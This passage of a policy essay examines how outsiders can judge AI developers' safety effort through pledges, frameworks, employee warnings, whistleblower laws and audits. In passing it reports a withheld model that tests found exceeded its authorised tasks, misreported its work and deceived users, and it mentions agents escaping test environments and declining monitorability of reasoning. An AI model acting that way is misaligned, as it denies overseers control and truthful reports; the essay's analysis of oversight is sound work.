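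Outsiders also have to be suspicious enough when information is missing. The economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before the law, the low-fat dressings carried labels and most of the fattier ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost sales after the law, so some shoppers had evidently not realized that a missing label suggested a high fat content.

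### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. This looked like a good signal, because computing power is expensive and a company that cared little about the research would not want to give up so much of it.

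But OpenAI got the credit when it announced the promise, and only delivering the computing power would be expensive. The promised amount also became a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power as the company grew. If that total doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), 20% of what OpenAI had in 2023 would be 2.5% of what it had three years later. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much the team would receive each year.

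OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team had never received close to 20%. A few months later Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety efforts across the company. This is much easier to meet, because the company decides what counts as a safety effort and could include protections that paying customers would expect anyway.

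OpenAI's records of who used its processors would largely settle the matter. The company must know roughly how much computing power the team received, so outsiders have good reason to treat a failure to publish the figure as a bad sign. They have much less reason to do so when a developer may never have measured what it doesn't publish.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists later closures. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. The dispute over the Preparedness team came a month later.

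OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the July merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics expected safety work to have less power to delay a product after the merger. As in the earlier example of two engineers, either could be right.

The closures are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI did less safety work, but better evidence that outsiders should not rely on a promise made to a particular team. Superalignment had a four-year task but lasted less than a year, and after it closed nobody was responsible for claiming the rest of the computing power it had been promised.

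### The 2023 pledges to the White House

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it reported the models' limitations. A company passed an item if its own published documents showed it had done what it promised.

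The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Their average on this was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence. A company might not publish how it guards its weights because the details would help a thief, so silence about this is a weaker sign of neglect than silence about a model's known limitations. Some of the 16 companies also do not mainly develop models, and Wang and colleagues thought that promises about weights suited those companies poorly.

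High scores are just as hard to interpret. A company could use a document it had written itself to pass the item on whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. OpenAI earned the highest overall score for a period in which it closed two safety teams. The scores also can't show what the pledges changed, because a company could pass an item by describing something it was already doing. The researchers recommended that future pledges specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report their progress, perhaps after six months.

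### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The text says only that companies "should" adopt these protections. Companies may choose their own evaluators and decide whether to publish the findings, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*, and the accord specifies no penalties.

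Signing the accord required very little of a careless company. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit independent evaluators, and NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the other steps in some form. Their signatures are therefore almost no evidence of extra effort.

The accord became easier to check on 3 December, when the six companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.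 The controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Outsiders can easily see whether a company has named an auditor by the new year. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and each company writes its own minimum standards. A careless company could meet every deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor and setting standards it already satisfies.

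### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A safety framework is a company's written policy for managing catastrophic risks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

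Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best-scoring practice for every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding and overseeing | 20% | 75% |

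The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also helped write the ideal framework behind the criteria. The right-hand column is a fairer test, because at least one AI company had already committed to each of those practices. The gap is widest in oversight, where companies can borrow methods from other industries instead of waiting for new research.

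The study's findings about wording matter more than its totals. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". None scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. A careless company that promises to stop when a test score passes 50 risks breaking that promise and being caught. It runs no such risk if it promises only to consider stopping when danger becomes severe. Vague frameworks therefore fail Spence's test, because a careless company can adopt one as easily as a careful company can.

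Gaps in a framework can be more informative than its promises. A company with a senior executive in charge of risk could easily say so and prove it, but of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Three others mentioned something similar, and the median score was zero. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies may have had these safeguards and not thought to mention them, but they had little reason to hide them. Most frameworks also contained almost nothing about looking for unknown dangers. That gap is harder to interpret, because a company could look for such dangers without having a set procedure to describe.

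Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. They found this before February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They caution that what a company writes may not match what it does. Even if a framework scored 100%, outsiders would not know whether staff ran the promised tests properly or whether executives read the results.

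### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that tests had also found more deception than in the previous model.

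This is better evidence of care than a framework, because testers had to find the problem and executives had to act on their report. In the example from the first section, a lax team in a careless company stopped a dangerous flaw only 6% of the time.

Shelving a model is better evidence of safety effort if a careless company would have released it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI announced its decision on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a new model. That timing made the decision look expensive, but the report adds that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions, so it had not lost its investment. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. At the conference it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update to a different model at a fifth of Astra's price,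 The Standard reported.

OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A scandal over a deceptive model would have been unusually damaging that week, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and the White House accord was a day away.

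Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer would have withheld this model 80% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time. Someone who was 50% confident that OpenAI was careful should then become 67% confident after it withheld the model. If customers and politics would have led a careless developer to withhold it 70% of the time, that confidence should rise only to 53%. The truth probably lies between these two cases, because a careless developer might not have tested for deception thoroughly enough to find it.

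OpenAI had also paused some of its work on Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities. Several sacrifices are stronger evidence than one, but all of these came after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was under close scrutiny. Withholding a profitable, popular model when few people were watching would be more convincing, but outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

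In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. OpenAI gave good evidence of care in September, but it is not obliged to apply the same standard to its next model, and outsiders do not know exactly what that standard was.

### Laws that require publication

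A law can strengthen these signs by making companies publish and by punishing those that lie. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does both. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must explain significant changes to the framework, which makes it harder to weaken it quietly. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

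The European Union's AI Act relies more on a regulator. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. From August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information in answer to a formal request is itself an offence.

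The difference in fines could determine whether a developer profits from lying. Suppose that a developer with $20 billion of turnover could save $20 million by falsely claiming to monitor all its training runs, and that investigators would prove the lie one time in ten. A $1 million fine would cost it $100,000 on average, which is far too little to deter the lie. A fine of 3% of turnover would cost it $60 million on average, which is enough. A company caught lying also loses customers' trust, and investors in a listed company such as Anthropic may sue if it misled them.

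SB 53 also gives developers a reason to publish vague frameworks, because it punishes them for breaking their own commitments. A company that promises only to consider pausing probably cannot break the law by carrying on, as it could if it had promised to pause. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. The EU's code reduces the incentive to be vague by setting criteria for the framework's contents, but the framework goes to a regulator, so the public may see less of it.

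Officials have also started to investigate developers on other grounds. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI and demanded records on advertising, user data and internal policies. The Standard, citing a Washington Post story, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has begun a broad inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, but adds that the inquiry's scope is unclear. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Such inquiries could make even voluntary promises more credible, because an investigator with a subpoena can compare a company's public claims with its internal records, which ordinary outsiders cannot do.

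### Whether weak promises are worth having

Defenders of voluntary promises argue that such promises give critics a standard to cite. Without OpenAI's 20% pledge, a complaint that the Superalignment team was short of processors would have been an ordinary dispute about budgets. The pledge let reporters ask whether OpenAI had kept its word. Likewise, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, critics could quote the original.

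Voluntary promises can also become law. Companies agreed in Seoul to write safety frameworks voluntarily, and within two years California and the EU had created legal duties around them. The 2026 accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Once one company has made a specific commitment, its rivals also find it harder to argue that such a commitment is impractical.

The main objection is that a promise can take the place of a stronger rule. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can also make a company look as if it is acting when nothing has changed. And because critics can embarrass only companies that have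 promised something, other companies have a reason to promise less.

Specific promises are easier for outsiders to check. Critics could cite the 20% pledge because it contained a number, even an ambiguous one, but nobody can show that a company has failed to "consider" a pause. Weak promises are therefore worth having if they are precise enough for outsiders to see when they are broken and do not delay a more effective law. The accord meets the first condition because it sets dates. But even if all six companies announce an auditor by 31 December, outsiders will still need to know what the auditors may see and who can dismiss them.

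## Employees as a source of information about safety

Until outside auditors start work, a developer's staff are the best source of information about its safety effort. They know whether testers searched hard for problems and whether executives read the results. When staff say nothing in public, outsiders can't tell whether they have no concerns or are afraid to raise them.

### Warnings and silence

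Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year staff publicly warn about safety at 30% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. A warning then triples the odds that a developer is careless, so someone who started at even odds would become 75% confident of it. A year without a warning is weaker evidence, because most careless developers also go a year without one. It multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. If the years are independent, five without a warning multiply those odds by about 3.5.

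If fear of reprisal prevents three in five warnings at both kinds of developer, the yearly rates fall to 12% at careless developers and 4% at careful ones. A warning still triples the odds that a developer is careless, but a quiet year multiplies the odds that it is careful by only 1.09, and five quiet years by only 1.5. Fear therefore leaves the warnings that do get out as credible as before but makes silence almost useless as evidence of care. This also hurts careful developers, who get little credit when their staff have nothing to complain about.

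Fear may reduce employee warnings more at some developers than at others. If only careless developers threaten their staff, their rate of warnings might fall from 30% to 8% while the rate at careful developers stays at 10%. A warning would then be slight evidence that a developer is careful, and ranking developers by number of complaints would make the careless ones look safer.

Some people would also warn the public wherever they worked, and a company that recruits people who fear an AI catastrophe will employ more of them. Specific claims are better evidence than general warnings, because a careful developer's staff could seldom make them truthfully. In 2024, for example, The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4 Omni to meet a release date. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing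 staff* (2024), a company representative said that it had "squeezed" the testing into a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners, but it and the employees agreed that the testing took a week.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). The threat of leaving can make managers take a complaint seriously. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without their money.

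An AI developer that can easily replace its researchers is in a similar position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten members of a safety team each have a 20% chance of objecting to a dangerous release. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one objects. If six of them leave and their replacements never object, that chance falls to 59%.

Jan Leike raised his objections within OpenAI before he resigned. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" before he reached a breaking point. The public learned of the dispute through his resignation, but he could no longer argue his side in meetings.

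Staying at a company doesn't guarantee employees influence over it. Hirschman described how officials who opposed the Vietnam War inside President Johnson's administration became its official dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. A safety team can end up in the same role. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" and that Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed.

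Hirschman also pointed out that some organisations affect people even after they leave. Someone who resigns from an AI developer still faces the risks it creates, which is a reason either to stay and argue or to leave and say why. Many leave quietly instead. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness in July 2024 without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team and revealed this on LinkedIn. He said he wanted to get back to building things. Outsiders could not tell whether either change was related to safety.

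### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI used non-disparagement terms under which former staff who criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned. The New York Times reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, was prepared to lose about $1.7 million of shares when he refused to sign such terms. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

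OpenAI said it voided these terms for all current and former employees in May 2024. In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people who have worked at Google DeepMind published an open letter (reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*). The signers asked AI companies to drop such terms, let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who went public after internal channels failed.

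The next month, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could illegally penalise staff for going to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected their right to contact any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff asked for the agreements, but OpenAI had not supplied them by the start of August, Press Herald reported.

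Withdrawing the terms made employees' later silence more informative. It did little to clarify their earlier silence, because people who kept quiet then may have been protecting their savings.

### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025, announced his resignation in a public letter in February 2026. He had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, so he knew some of the company's precautions well. Much of the letter gave his opinions about the world. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) describes its references to poets and its warning of a series of interconnected crises.

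In one sentence, however, Sharma described his time at Anthropic, writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as The American Bazaar reported. The sentence doesn't identify a decision that outsiders could examine, and staff at a careful company might also find it hard to live up to their values. About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the sentence doesn't show that Sharma had this in mind.

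Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His most informative claim, reported in The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*, was that executives and senior researchers he worked with chose moderate language for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

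Unlike outsiders, Coxon could hear those conversations. But fear among AI researchers is only indirect evidence about how hard they work to prevent a disaster. Coxon had also worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so he had less opportunity to see how thoroughly either company tested its finished models.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. His reply is stronger evidence than the resignation, because his job put him in a good position to know about any such plan and he still worked for the company his answer embarrassed. It also suggests that Anthropic's staff could speak fairly freely at the time.

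David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn. He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, The Indian Express reports. He therefore knew how some of the documents that outsiders use to gauge its safety effort were produced. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he believed was needed. He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

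Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* adds that Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields and wanted new science before anyone built significantly more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and it had recently done both.

OpenAI says openly that it learns from releasing its models, so the disagreement is mainly about whether this approach is careful enough. Robinson's experience makes his judgement valuable, but outsiders cannot check it as they could check a claim that staff had skipped a test. Former employees may be free to criticise, but they usually still have a duty to protect confidential information. They can therefore publish their conclusions more safely than their evidence, which may be one reason so many warnings are vague.

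### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. The Standard reported that Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

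They gave different accounts of what the company had told them. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He said the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, The Indian Express reported.

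Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT staff again to remove her access, Financial Express reports.

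On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what they were allowed to do. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with other safety specialists. They denied telling The Information, a news site, about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

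OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, agreed that monitoring was important, and was completing contracts with outside assessors. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

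OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies involved. Its October statement did not give a more specific reason, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR, which could describe what Korbak told it, declined to comment. Outsiders don't know whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*.

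The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* cites the researchers' letter as saying that nearly 400 OpenAI employees had signed a July petition for an industry-wide slowdown, so the company was not dismissing everyone who disagreed with it. But a company that wanted to frighten its critics would need to dismiss only a few prominent ones. OpenAI's ordinary reasons for keeping personnel matters private do not explain why it would refuse to give the three researchers themselves a written account, which Balesni publicly invited it to provide. If Korbak's description is accurate, that refusal counts against the company, though not decisively.

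An earlier dispute involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024. He said he had written a critical memo and refused to sign a letter calling for the board to resign. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, and noted that OpenAI had not responded to it in more than a week.

More evidence may come out in court. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which two of the three researchers had helped investigate. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

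The dismissals can discourage warnings whatever OpenAI's motive was, because its remaining staff cannot be sure of it either. Suppose an employee would lose $3 million of shares if dismissed and thinks speaking out carries a 2% risk of dismissal. The expected cost of speaking out is $60,000. If the October dismissals raise that estimate to 10%, the expected cost rises to $300,000. Robinson criticised OpenAI after the dismissals, but he had already resigned. Silence from current staff has therefore been weaker evidence that OpenAI is careful since October than it was in September, when Korbak could joke about his freedom to complain.

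### What whistleblower laws protect

Legal protection can make it less risky for employees to warn others about safety problems. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models, and the EU's general whistleblower directive now covers violations of its AI Act. In the US Senate, Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

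| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of the state's rules for AI developers | Breaches of EU law in many areas, including the AI Act | Failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; violations of federal law; security lapses |
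| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues with power to investigate | Employers and authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues with power to act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Not passed |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. Late amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), and a pretraining researcher such as Coxon would probably not be covered either. Staff whom SB 53 leaves out can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal (*Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law*). That law is little help to an engineer who sees something dangerous but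 legal.

The danger also has to be very large. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. An employee who noticed a hole in a test environment would need reasonable cause to believe it could lead to harm on that scale.

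SB 53's rules on proof protect employees more strongly. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee first has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company, which holds the records, then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

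Under California's whistleblower law for AI employees, employees can sue for damages, but only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A large developer could worry more about having to explain a dismissal in court than about a $1 million fine.

The October dispute shows that an employee's legal protection can depend on whom they tell. If SB 53 applied to Korbak's job, it could protect the concerns he raised with managers about monitoring, provided that he reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger. The law would not protect what he told METR, which is not on its list of recipients, and it does not protect posts on social media.

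The EU directive is the only one of the three that protects some statements to the public. Staff can go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can also do so if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the problem. If the employer punishes them, it has to prove it had another reason. But the directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, and it works through the national laws of EU members, so it probably offers little to someone in a San Francisco office.

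The US federal bill would fill several of California's gaps. It sets no minimum number of deaths. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Those who won a case would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, with interest. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration. But the bill would not protect disclosures to reporters or outside evaluators either. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in committee.

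### Legitimate secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A description of how AI agents escaped from a test environment could help someone attack that environment, and details of a new training method could help a less careful rival catch up. The 2024 open letter accepted that critics should protect trade secrets. Privacy was another legitimate concern in Wang's case, because an executive's inbox may contain personal information about job applicants and colleagues.

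Leaks can also make a company less safe by making its executives secretive. Suppose that 50 employees know about a serious flaw and each has a 5% chance of reporting it to a regulator. If they decide independently, there is a 92% chance that the regulator hears of it. If executives respond to leaks by telling only five people about such flaws, that chance falls to 23%, and fewer people can help fix the flaws.

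Restricting who may receive a secret does less harm than banning staff from sharing it with anyone. A regulator can learn that executives ignored a warning without learning how the company trains its models, and can keep what it learns confidential. The EU directive goes further and treats disclosures of trade secrets as lawful when they meet its conditions.

Outside evaluators need similar rules because they depend on staff to explain what they are looking at. The three researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI said its policies were clear. If the company had written down beforehand what its staff could tell METR, employees could have proved that they followed the rules, and OpenAI could have identified any rule they broke.

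## Outside audits and inspectors

Auditors look for problems, while whistleblower laws help only if an employee notices a problem and decides to report it. Auditors can also find carelessness before it hurts anyone, so a penalty based on their findings avoids some of the weaknesses of a penalty imposed only after a disaster.

### Why checking effort can work

Suppose again that a developer saves $200 million a year by being careless. Let a be the chance of an audit in a given year, d the chance that the audit finds the shortfall, and F the penalty. Care pays if

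a × d × F ≥ $200 million.

With a penalty of $2 billion, a combined chance of 10% is enough, for example from an audit every other year that finds the shortfall one time in five. In the earlier example, a penalty imposed only after a disaster had to reach $20 billion. The firm with $5 billion could not pay that, but it can pay $2 billion.

Auditors have a good chance of finding careless work because it leaves traces all year. If a developer fails to monitor 30% of its training runs, an auditor who picks 20 runs at random has a 99.9% chance of picking at least one unmonitored run. If the developer fails to monitor only 5%, the chance is still 64%.

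A clean audit is also better evidence of care than a clean record. In the earlier example of a month-long inspection, inspectors found serious neglect at 5% of careful developers and 50% of careless ones. An inspection that finds no serious neglect therefore multiplies the odds that a developer is careful by 1.9, compared with 1.23 for twenty years without a disaster.

The chance of detection needed to make care worth its cost depends on the penalty. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion of turnover at most $600 million, and at that penalty the combined chance of detection would have to be one in three. At California's $1 million, care would cost more than the fine even if detection were certain. Bad publicity can add to the penalty, but the White House accord lets companies decide whether to publish what their auditors find.

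### Random inspections in California

The economists David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson tested whether inspections make workplaces safer in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there, so comparing inspected workplaces with others could make inspections look harmful. But California's safety agency also picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't.

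Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or put firms out of business.

This is good evidence that a visit from an independent inspector can change how much care a firm takes. But the inspectors had a rule book and could see many of the hazards, such as a missing guard on a machine. Injuries were also common enough for researchers to count. An AI inspector has no comparable rule book, and nobody could measure the effect of inspections on catastrophes that have not happened.

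### Auditors whom the audited company pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants in a two-year experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

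Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates. Independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that had broken a limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The rule changes were introduced together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

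In the audit condition, d is therefore the chance that an auditor finds a shortfall *and reports it*. If AI auditors reported only 7 of every 59 shortfalls they found, the combined chance would fall from 10% to about 1.2%, and the penalty would have to rise from $2 billion to about $17 billion. That is nearly as much as the penalty for disasters, and again more than the firm could pay.

More frequent inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes another Gujarat experiment, run alongside the first, in which the same four economists doubled how often the regulator inspected some plants and had it choose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The economists concluded that the regulator's staff had already been using their knowledge to target the worst polluters, which random visits usually missed. Inspectors of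 AI companies should therefore be free to follow up tips from employees as well as to sample at random.

### Narrow scope, staged effort and missing standards

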